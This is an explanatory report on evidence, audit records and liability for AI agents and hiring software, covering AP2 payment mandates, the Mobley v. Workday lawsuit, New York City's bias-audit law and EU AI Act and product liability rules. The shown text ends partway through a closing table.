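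PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a FIDO working group will draw on both AP2 and a similar Mastercard framework, Verifiable Intent, so the final standard may differ from the current version of AP2. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, notes that donating AP2 helps Google stay deeply involved in this market.

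AP2 provides evidence about a purchase but does not settle who pays when something goes wrong. Version 0.1 of AP2 gives the example of an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red. If the user approved the final basket, the signed mandate shows that they approved the blue shoes. If the agent bought the shoes while the user was away, the adjudicator can see that the order differs from the user's instructions. But Version 0.1 also states that each payment network will set its own liability terms and that these examples are only a guide. Version 0.2 does not cover dispute procedures, the retention of mandates or delegation between shopping agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* adds that American error-resolution rules and card networks' liability terms are still written on the assumption that the payer is human.

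Under version 0.1, the user, merchant or card issuer should usually be accountable. The AI agent should be accountable only if it made a crucial decision that was wrong. An agent can't pay compensation, so a company would have to. The document doesn't specify whether that would be the model company, the harness vendor or the business that offered the agent, and a supply chain auditor needs to establish this.

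### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

To show what the email agent disclosed, its log would have to contain the same customer data. The company would have another sensitive copy to protect, although under privacy law it should keep no more personal data than necessary. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting hashes and redacted summaries in the main log and keeping fuller records under stricter access controls. But redacted fields count as missing, so if the company removes too much, it may be impossible to tell from the records whether the agent followed the company's privacy policy. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but don't establish which privacy techniques would preserve enough detail for an audit.

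A hash can also reveal the order it was made from. If a shop sells only a few thousand products, a payment company could calculate the hash of every likely order and look for a match. AP2 therefore requires shops to use a signing method with a random element, so that two identical orders produce different hashes.

Deletion is also awkward, because removing an entry breaks the chain. A company could keep personal data elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain. It could then delete a customer's data on request without breaking the chain, but the deleted data would no longer be available as evidence.

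Storage is probably a smaller problem for most deployers. If an agent handles 10,000 requests a day, with three model calls per request and 20 kilobytes of text per call, the full traces would take up 600 megabytes a day, or about 220 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. Reading them would take more work. Ojewale and colleagues expect large systems to generate millions of records, and auditors would need software to search and summarise them.

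Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because a supplier may refuse to share its logs. Ojewale and colleagues propose that it instead publish a signed pointer, which contains a reference to an entry in its private log and a few harmless details, such as the model version and a hash. If a model company did this for the hidden standing instructions that it adds to every request, the shop couldn't read them. But if a court later ordered the company to produce them, it could use the hash to check whether the company had replaced them after an incident. The company could still delete the instructions, but the pointer would show that they had existed.

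### Proof of permission and good judgement

The £240 refund would have passed every check in the delegation chain, because the shop had authorised refunds of up to £300, the agents stayed within that limit, and all the signatures were valid. But it still broke the shop's returns policy. The shop could have added the 30-day limit to the permission, but only if it had thought of this in advance and the payment company could check the delivery date.

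AP2 has the same weakness. The more freedom users give an agent, the less their mandates prove about whether it chose well. If a mandate lists 50 acceptable pairs of sneakers instead of naming one, an agent could always choose the pair at the top of the page and still comply. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft procedure for disputes between agents, likewise rejects the assumption that a valid cryptographic proof shows that someone has fulfilled a contract.

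*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes evidence that a company followed a process from evidence that lets a reviewer judge whether the process was adequate for the risks. Solozobov judges that conventional rule-based systems fully provide five of six necessary kinds of record, while AI agents fully provide none. This assessment applies Solozobov's own criteria to types of system and doesn't measure real products, and a well-instrumented agent might do better.

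Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, would base responsibility on two further facts about each company. One is its causal contribution:

κ = P(harm in the actual run) − P(harm in the same run without the company's relevant decisions).

If the shop's old policy page raised the probability of a refund from 10% to 90%, the shop's contribution would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The other is whether a reasonably informed company in the same position should have foreseen the harm. If not, its individual share of responsibility is zero, however large its contribution. Unlike the Shapley value, this test could distinguish the shop from a payment company that had never seen the returns policy. Hu and colleagues accept that nobody can observe κ directly, so auditors would have to estimate it, for example by replaying the run with one thing changed.

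Signed records are more useful for deciding what a company should have foreseen. Suppose the harness vendor had sent the shop a signed notice that its search did not filter out old documents, and the shop had signed a receipt. An auditor could then show that the shop knew about the risk before the refund. Without such a notice, each company could later claim it had expected the other to deal with the old page.

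## Mobley v. Workday: examining a vendor's hiring software through a lawsuit

Records are of little use to an auditor if the companies holding them refuse to share them. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence through a process called discovery, and a judge can order a reluctant company to comply. *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in a federal court in San Francisco, has tested how well discovery works when thousands of companies use one vendor's hiring software.

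No court has decided whether Workday is liable. The rulings so far concern which claims the plaintiffs can bring, who can join them and what evidence they can get. The features at issue aren't AI agents in the current sense, because they score, rank or suggest job applicants and don't carry out a task over many steps. But the case raises the same problem as the refund agent, because a supplier built the software, its customers chose the settings, and the rejected applicants couldn't see the software or the settings.

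### A complaint against the vendor alone

Workday's software collects and sorts job applications for employers. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, uses AI to extract skills from a job posting and an application, then labels the match as strong, good, fair or low. Workday bought HiredScore in 2024 and now offers two of its features. Spotlight rates how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds people who might suit an opening.

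Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and that employers rejected every application. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, mainly under three federal laws that prohibit employment discrimination based on race, age and disability. According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not alleged enough to bring Workday under these laws, but she allowed him to amend it.

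In July 2024 Lin let part of the amended complaint proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the argument that Workday was an employment agency. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. They depend on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent, meaning that the employers had delegated a function to it.

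The theory is available because the three laws cover an employer's legal agents as well as the employer. Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports that Lin relied on a 1984 appeal decision, under which a legal agent can be liable in its own right if an employer has delegated work that employers traditionally do themselves. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated the rejection of applicants. Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and discards everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be a legal agent, because the employer chose the rule and the software only applied it.

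At this stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true, so the ruling establishes only that Workday could be a legal agent. The evidence that software had rejected Mobley was indirect. Some rejection emails had arrived outside business hours, within an hour of his application. Lin thought that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the claim that Workday had used biased training data, made it plausible that Workday's software had rejected him automatically. A rejection in the middle of the night is good evidence that nobody read the application, but the software may have been applying an employer's own "knockout" rule, such as a minimum qualification, as the law firm Seyfarth points out.

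### The age collective

In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Lin let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Each person must opt in to this kind of collective action, and the court then considers the questions they share. Workday could challenge the preliminary decision once the parties had gathered more evidence.

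To belong to the collective, a person must have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020, and Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending it. The result must also have reached the employer, unless the software rejected the person automatically. Workday objected that nobody could belong because it never recommends anyone. Lin replied that Workday's own website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and that a person labelled "low" could count as not recommended. Lin left the parties to work out whether people labelled "good" or "fair" also counted. The answer could considerably change the size of the collective, although the software would have treated everyone the same way.

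Workday also argued that there was no common policy, because employers choose whether to use the AI features and the effects may differ from one employer to another. Lin answered that statistics can show an overall effect even if the effect is smaller or absent at some employers. The applicants didn't have to prove that they were qualified, because the alleged harm was having to compete on unequal terms, though qualifications could still affect who receives damages. The plaintiffs could therefore win an order to change the software without proving why any particular employer rejected Mobley.

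In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to applicants assessed by the HiredScore features and deferred Workday's objection that these features used different algorithms. More than 15,000 people have joined. Accounts of the case often cite the figure of 1.1 billion, which is Workday's count of all the applications that employers rejected using its software in the period. Most of those may have involved neither AI nor an applicant over 40.

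### The discovery order of 29 May 2026

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare how the software treated older and younger applicants. They asked for Workday's bias tests and for its customers' applicant data. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles evidence disputes in the case, refused both requests.

#### Why the bias tests stayed private

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, but usually not the underlying facts. The plaintiffs argued that test code written by data scientists, and its results, were such facts. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood list Beeler's reasons for disagreeing: Workday had said that its lawyers curated the test data, that the purpose was legal advice and not business, and that it had not submitted the data to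 a regulator.

The lawyers' choice of data mattered. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that Beeler drew on an earlier case. In that case, raw data was not privileged, but a lawyer's decisions about what to include and how to analyse it were, because they could reveal the lawyer's thinking. Beeler extended the protection to the data, code and results of Workday's tests, but just copying a lawyer into an engineer's emails would not have been enough.

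The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by publishing an "AI Fact Sheet" that mentioned its bias testing. Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough to give it up. Workday had not argued in court that the tests showed its tools to be fair, and if it did, it would risk having to produce them. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests for bias without disclosing the results.

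Accounts differ on which products the ruling covers. Favro, in *AI Governance*, describes lawyer-directed testing of Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch, while Houston Harbaugh quotes a passage of the order that mentions only Candidate Skills Match. The difference may matter because, according to the plaintiffs, an external auditor received test data for Spotlight in 2023. They argued unsuccessfully that this disclosure also waived the privilege.

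A reasonable argument for protecting such tests is that a company may not test at all if it expects to have to give every bad result to an opponent. But the ruling also gives vendors a reason to put lawyers in charge of their most revealing tests. Houston Harbaugh, writing for lawyers who defend employers and vendors, recommends deciding from the start which tests lawyers will direct and keeping privileged tests separate from those done for regulators.

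#### Why Workday did not "control" data on its own systems

A party to a federal lawsuit has to produce relevant material in its "possession, custody, or control". Workday hosts its customers' applicant data, but its contracts say the customers own it. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) considers the contract wording almost decisive. The contracts let Workday disclose the data if the law requires it, but customers can ask a court to prevent this. Beeler concluded that Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand and so did not control it.

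A year earlier, Lin had cited the contracts' exception for court orders as a reason to believe Workday could get enough data to notify possible members of the collective. Beeler found that the same exception did not give Workday control of the data. The rulings are compatible because they concern different tasks, but together they show how uncertain access to data can be even when one company stores all of it. Lin upheld Beeler's order on 24 June 2026, calling it "well-reasoned". Earlier that month, Lin had asked Workday to address whether it possessed the data even without control of it. Houston Harbaugh does not report an answer.

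The employers were the other obvious source of the data. Workday had suggested as early as 2025 that the plaintiffs subpoena its customers, according to Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025). The plaintiffs did, but some of the companies told them to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to resolve this together.

The table shows who holds the main evidence.

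| Holder | Evidence | Obstacle for the plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Workday | How the features work, which customers switched them on, and the scores they gave | Scores for individual applicants belong with the customers' data |
| Workday's lawyers and the staff who assist them | Bias-test data, code and results | Privilege |
| Employers | Their settings, their applicants' data, and what recruiters did with the scores | A separate subpoena for each employer, and some refer the plaintiffs to Workday |
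| Applicants | Their age, their applications and the rejection emails | They usually don't know whether the software scored them |

The two refusals together hurt the plaintiffs more than either would alone. The plaintiffs would have less need for Workday's analysis if they had the applicant data to run their own, and they would need less data from employers if they had Workday's tests. Because they have neither, they must assemble records from hundreds of companies before they can begin the comparison.

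Beeler did order Workday to hand over certain workforce reports and documents it had filed under federal rules on equal employment and government contracts, because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff. These records are relevant to whether Workday knew of possible disparities, but they are a poor substitute for the missing data. The standard federal workforce report counts employees by race, sex and type of job, but not age, and it doesn't show how the software scored anyone.

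The plaintiffs' side caused some of the delay. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in January 2026 Lin cited evidence that their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". According to a court order published by Justia, the lawyers had apparently not downloaded volumes of documents for months after receiving them, and had failed to follow up on a request for customer data and bias tests. An audit through a lawsuit depends on the skill and persistence of whoever brings the case, and the 15,000 people who joined this one have little control over either.

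### The rulings of June 2026 and Workday's November filings

On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its headquarters in the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that Workday had argued it could be liable as a legal agent only if its customers were liable. Lin disagreed, citing a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes a legal agent directly liable for the regulated activities it carries out for an employer. If Lin's ruling stands, an applicant can pursue the vendor without first proving a case against each employer.

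Lin also removed a new argument that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own job applicants, because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that federal age discrimination law allows job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Workday could raise that question again after a final judgment, so the federal age claim could still fail for a reason unrelated to how the software works.

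On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to reject the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

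That is a serious weakness in an age discrimination case, though it results partly from the split in the evidence. In 2025 Lin expected that graduation years or work history could often stand in for age. Workday's summary doesn't make clear whether the plaintiffs failed to get such details or had them and didn't use them.

Workday also makes a statistical argument. The plaintiffs applied to 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not, and they reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups. This comparison is weak because employers chose whether to use the features, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Most job applications also fail anyway, so a list of rejections can hide a large disparity.

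Suppose that 2% of older applicants and 4% of younger ones get an interview at employers using the features, while the figures at other employers are 3% and 4%. An older applicant would hardly notice the difference between 98 rejections per 100 applications at employers using the features and 97 at the others. Yet older applicants would have half the younger applicants' chance of an interview at employers using the features, and three quarters of it at the others. To detect this, the plaintiffs would need interview rates for both age groups at both kinds of employer.

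Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. They were still pending on 25 November, when *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) described them. If Lin breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few could probably afford the statistical work the claim requires.

### Who decided to reject the applicants?

The plaintiffs allege that employers handed the first round of hiring to Workday, whose software scores and filters applicants, and that in many cases applicants cannot advance unless they pass its screening. They cite Workday's marketing, which promised to reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". An employer that receives thousands of applications may never look at those ranked near the bottom, so a low score could end an application even if the software doesn't formally reject anyone.

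Workday replies that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. Customers choose whether to switch on each feature and how to configure it, and two companies built the features using different training data. Workday argues that a court would therefore have to examine each job separately to find out whether the employer had delegated anything. It also says that its AI can't reject an applicant without some involvement by the employer. Lin pointed out in 2025 that the claim doesn't depend on automatic rejection, since a recommendation can also influence a decision.

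Both accounts could be true of different employers. One recruiter may read every application and ignore the labels, while another may open only those marked "strong". A log of clicks would help distinguish these recruiters, but it would not establish how much the label affected their decisions. If a recruiter rejects nearly everyone marked "low", the label may have persuaded the recruiter, or the recruiter may have rejected applicants for lacking the same skill that led the software to mark them "low".

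A randomised test like the one researchers ran on shopping agents could separate these explanations. An employer could hide the labels for a random half of applications and see whether recruiters chose different people. Workday could test the software itself by submitting pairs of applications that differed only in graduation year. Neither test would show what happened to Mobley in 2017, but both could provide better evidence about the system than 15,000 accounts of rejection. The plaintiffs can't run the tests without cooperation or a court order.

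### Chang's argument about control

The legal-agent theory also has a problem. Under the common law, a legal agent acts on someone else's behalf and subject to that person's control. An employer usually can't inspect Workday's scoring rules or supervise each score, so the employer may seem to lack control. A vendor could then argue that because its customers don't understand its product, it is an independent contractor and outside the federal laws.

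In *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, Chang (2026) argues that this is a mistake. The law requires a right of control, even if the employer rarely uses it, and a legal agent may exercise professional judgement that the employer can't direct. An employer that uses Workday can end the contract, disable or reconfigure features, and check and overrule the results. Chang concludes that the employer keeps enough control for Workday to be its legal agent, while delegating the moment-to-moment screening. Chang calls this arrangement "Functional Control Inversion" and considers it implicit in Lin's 2024 ruling.

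The argument is also meant to survive political change. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and in January 2025 the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law withdrew its guidance on AI hiring. Chang argues that neither change defeats the theory, because it depends on the text of the statute and the ordinary legal meaning of "agent". That seems right, although a court could accept the approach and still find that Workday doesn't meet the definition.

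To separate Workday from a spreadsheet company, Chang proposes to ask how much weight the software has in the decision:

- A vendor whose software rejects people before anyone reads their applications is a legal agent.
- A vendor that supplies a searchable database with no scores or filters is not.
- A vendor that supplies recommendations is a legal agent if recruiters almost always follow them, even if they remain free to disagree.

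The theory would also not cover a company that only publishes a model's weights for others to run, since no employer has delegated anything to it by contract. Under Chang's approach, a court would need to know what recruiters do with the scores, and employers hold most of that evidence.

Chang thinks the strongest objection is the practical one that such liability could cripple the software industry. Chang replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have lived with similar liability for decades, and that vendors and employers can divide the cost in their contracts. The reply is persuasive for a company of Workday's size. A small vendor might have less power to negotiate, and a promise to cover another company's losses is worth little if the company that made it can't pay.

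The problem of control seems harder to answer. Chang lists the powers to switch off features, change them or overrule them, but Workday cites the same powers to show that its customers make the decisions. An employer can also cancel a subscription to a spreadsheet, so the power to cancel doesn't distinguish hiring software from a spreadsheet. Chang's test therefore depends almost entirely on how much weight the software has in the decision, which would make a vendor's liability depend on how diligently its customers' recruiters read applications. Workday might be a legal agent for one employer and not for another that bought the same feature, and Workday makes a similar argument against collective treatment. Chang answers that the product's function should decide the matter for the whole group. Lin took that approach in 2025 but has yet to test the assumption against the evidence.

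### What New York City's bias audits measure

A law that requires employers to publish test results would avoid some of these obstacles. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. Responsibility for meeting these requirements falls on the employer, which deploys the tool, although a vendor may commission the audit.

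The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group. If a tool selects applicants, the ratio is

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the sample median. The auditor must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In this invented example, 1,000 people apply and 500 score above the median.

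| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Share | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 220 | 55% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 165 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 150 | 75 | 50% | 0.91 |
| Black women | 150 | 40 | 27% | 0.48 |

The ratio is 0.85 for women overall, which looks fairly harmless, and 0.70 for Black applicants overall. Only the figures that combine sex and race show that the disadvantage falls mostly on Black women. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish the 0.48 ratio and keep using the tool without violating this law.

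A low ratio doesn't show what caused the difference. The groups may have applied for different jobs or had different qualifications, and the calculation doesn't adjust for either. It also omits age and disability, so even a perfect audit under this law would provide no evidence about the age claim against Workday.

#### Combining several employers' data

One employer may have too few applicants for a reliable calculation, so the city's rules let an auditor combine past data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the combined audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. An existing user therefore can't rely entirely on other companies' results, but its own results may still not be visible in the combined figures.

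Suppose hiring software advances 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women at a small employer, an impact ratio of 0.5. At a larger employer with different settings, the same software advances 270 of 900 men and 270 of 900 women, a ratio of 1. Across both employers, it advances 29% of men and 28% of women, so the combined ratio is 0.97. The small employer could publish that combined ratio even though the software advanced its female applicants at half the rate of its male applicants.

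In the lawsuit, Workday argues against combining applicants from different employers because the employers differ, while the plaintiffs want a single overall result. Under Local Law 144, a vendor might well prefer the combined figure. An auditor should publish both the overall ratio and a separate ratio for each employer where there is enough data. The overall ratio describes the product in general use, and the separate ratios help identify employers whose settings or recruiters may be responsible for a disparity.

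#### Weak enforcement

The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules exclude a score that counts for no more than the recruiter's other criteria and doesn't override them. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can therefore conclude that it needs no audit. The city can't easily check that claim without seeing how the recruiters work.

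According to Mills, the maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, but someone has to detect the violation first. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The auditors also called the city's helpline with test complaints about automated hiring tools, and most of the calls never reached the department.

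## European law on suppliers and deployers, with British and American comparisons

New York City's law places duties on employers that use hiring tools, while European law also places duties on the companies that supply AI systems. The AI Act (2024) assigns duties to companies that build or use these systems, and regulators can fine companies that neglect those duties. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), determines who has to compensate people injured by defective products.

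### Which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties on records and suppliers apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. AI can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that other European laws regulate, such as a medical device. Hiring software like Workday's would normally be high-risk. The refund agent, PocketOS's coding agent and the shopping agents probably would not, so these duties would not have produced better records in those cases.

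The "provider" of a system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. An AI agent's provider is usually the harness vendor or an integrator (a company that assembles a product from other companies' parts). The model company normally supplies the provider and has separate duties as the maker of a "general-purpose" model.

### Logging under Articles 12 and 19

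The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes, and events that the provider and the deployer need to monitor the system.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must record when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. There is no such list for agents, and Article 12 largely leaves the choice of fields to the provider. A provider could record only the time and result of each decision and argue that this was enough, but an auditor would lack the text the model received and the tool calls it made. Nian and colleagues showed that a single missing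 field can make it impossible to check a rule. Technical standards may eventually specify the fields, but they are late.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Neither rule covers a model company that only supplies a component, so it may delete the full reasoning text on its servers sooner. The two articles also don't require logs to be tamper-evident.

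### How a customer can become the provider

Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to another company in three situations, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the official text:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
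- It changes the intended purpose of another system, which makes that system high-risk.

The last of these is the most likely to surprise a business that uses agents. If a recruitment firm bought a general office agent and told it, in one sentence, to rank job applicants, the firm would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need technical documentation, a quality management system and a formal assessment of whether the system complied with the Act.

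The original provider has to help the new one. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider does not have to give any of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is fair to a vendor whose customer ignored a warning, and it also lets a vendor avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms. The recruitment firm would then have duties it could not carry out.

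Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July amendments extended this requirement to suppliers of AI models and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model.

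This article of the Act deals most directly with the problem that no company can see the whole supply chain, but it doesn't list the records that a supplier must share. A small integrator may have to accept whatever a large model company offers and hope that a regulator later considers it sufficient.

### Deployers' duties and incident reports

Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and, if it controls the input data, make sure the data suit the system's purpose. If the shop's refund agent were high-risk, the duty on input data would probably cover the old policy page.

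A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 73 requires the provider to report the incident to the authorities, within two to 15 days depending on its type and severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The limit for a death is ten days. The provider must also investigate, and it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes without first telling the authorities. An integrator can freeze its own harness, but it may be unable to stop the model company from updating the model.

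Regulators will have much stronger powers than the outside auditors described so far. If one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the European Commission's AI Office usually supervises the system. The Office can inspect premises, demand access and explanations, and order a company to keep its data. If an integrator builds on another company's model, a national authority normally supervises the system while the Commission supervises the model, so each regulator may see only part of the evidence unless they share it.

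### What applies now and what has been postponed

The July amendments postponed most of these duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | Since 2 February 2025, with new bans on some sexual images from 2 December 2026 |
| Model companies' documentation for businesses that build on their models (Article 53) | Since 2 August 2025, though older models have until August 2027 |
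| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Logs, supplier agreements and deployers' duties (Articles 12, 19, 25 and 26) | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | In practice, the same two dates |

The law firm COBALT stresses in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the duty to tell people about AI took effect on time. The start date for incident reporting is less obvious, because the amendments don't list Article 73 among the postponed provisions. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define these systems don't apply yet. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also gives the later dates for incident reports.

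Even after those dates, a system already on the market will be exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether a new version of the underlying model would count as a significant change to an agent's design. If not, a provider could launch an agent in November 2027 and replace its model many times without ever having to comply.

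### An agent that chooses its own tools

The Act's categories work best when somebody decides in advance what a system is for and what it contains. "Agentic AI" appears only once in the July amendments, under "other emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes for the organisations that assess AI systems.

Suppose a clinic's booking agent receives a message in Polish and translates it with a service it finds online. The service mistranslates "swollen calf" as "tired leg", so the agent books a routine appointment. Article 25 requires an agreement with any company whose tools are "used or integrated in" a high-risk system, which seems to include the translation service. But the integrator could hardly have signed an agreement with a company the agent had found seconds earlier. If the translation service were free and open-source, the integrator would not need an agreement, though the mistake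 could do just as much harm.

The integrator could comply by limiting the agent to tools from companies it has agreements with. This restriction seems reasonable when a mistake could injure someone.

The rule on substantial modification is harder to apply. It covers changes that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affect the system's compliance or purpose. If the agent starts using a new tool by itself, no company has obviously made the change. A provider could avoid the problem by describing the range of tools the agent may choose from. Regulators would then have to check that the provider had tested the agent across that range, because it could otherwise describe the range so broadly that nothing would count as a modification. The Commission must publish guidelines on Article 25, which could settle some of these questions.

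### The Product Liability Directive

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, which the EU corrected in May.) It makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were at fault, and its definition of a product now includes software. A model that runs on its maker's servers can count as a component of the agent that uses it.

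A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court must consider, among other things, how the product was presented, how people could foreseeably use it, what it learned after release and how it interacts with other products. The last factor is particularly relevant to agents, since harm may come from a combination of parts that each work as promised.

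Only natural persons can claim under the directive. They can claim only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or lost data, and for the losses that follow from these. Property and data used only for work are excluded. Neither PocketOS nor the shop that lost £240 could have claimed, nor could an applicant whose only complaint was a rejection.

#### Evidence and presumptions

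A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the European Union's directive makes this easier in several ways. Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would be useful if there were thousands of pages of traces.

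A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use.

If a product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or the causal link is likely. Companies can rebut all of these presumptions.

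The penalty for withholding evidence gives the claimant an advantage that Mobley lacked against Workday. But a company that hosts its customers' data might again argue that the data are not its own to disclose. Courts will have to decide what "at the defendant's disposal" means.

The directive's preamble gives a product's lack of legally required logging as an example of a broken safety rule. Because the AI Act has been postponed, an agent without logs will not breach Article 12 until December 2027 at the earliest, so until then a claimant seeking compensation cannot use such a breach to establish a defect.

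#### Several liable companies

If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law, a right the directive calls recourse. A contract cannot limit a company's liability to the injured person, but it can affect recourse. For example, a manufacturer can agree not to seek recourse from a small company that supplies its software.

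#### Transposition into national law

A directive works through national legislation, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to pass theirs. They may not make their rules stricter or weaker than the directive unless it allows them to. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. The country's courts would have to interpret its existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and an injured person might have a claim against the state for the delay.

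### A booking agent harms a patient

In this invented case, a European integrator starts selling a booking agent for clinics in September 2028. The agent uses an American company's model and sorts patients' messages by urgency. In November, a patient writes that their calf has been swollen and painful since a long flight, which may be a sign of a blood clot. The agent labels the message routine and books an appointment in 12 days. Before the appointment, the clot moves to the patient's lung and causes lasting damage.

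Three things contributed. The integrator had never tested the agent on messages about blood clots. The model company had updated its model in October, after which the agent rated such messages as less urgent. The clinic had switched off a setting that sent doubtful cases to a nurse.

The agent is probably high-risk, either as a triage system or as a medical device, because it sorts patients by urgency. Under the July amendments, AI used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component, but this exception does not cover a system whose failure would endanger health. The integrator might argue that it sold only a convenient way to fill a calendar. An agent that only offered available appointments in date order would have a better case for being outside the high-risk rules.

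| Company | Role under the AI Act | Records it must keep | Can the patient sue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Provider | Technical documentation for ten years; logs it controls for at least six months | Yes, as the manufacturer, without proving fault |
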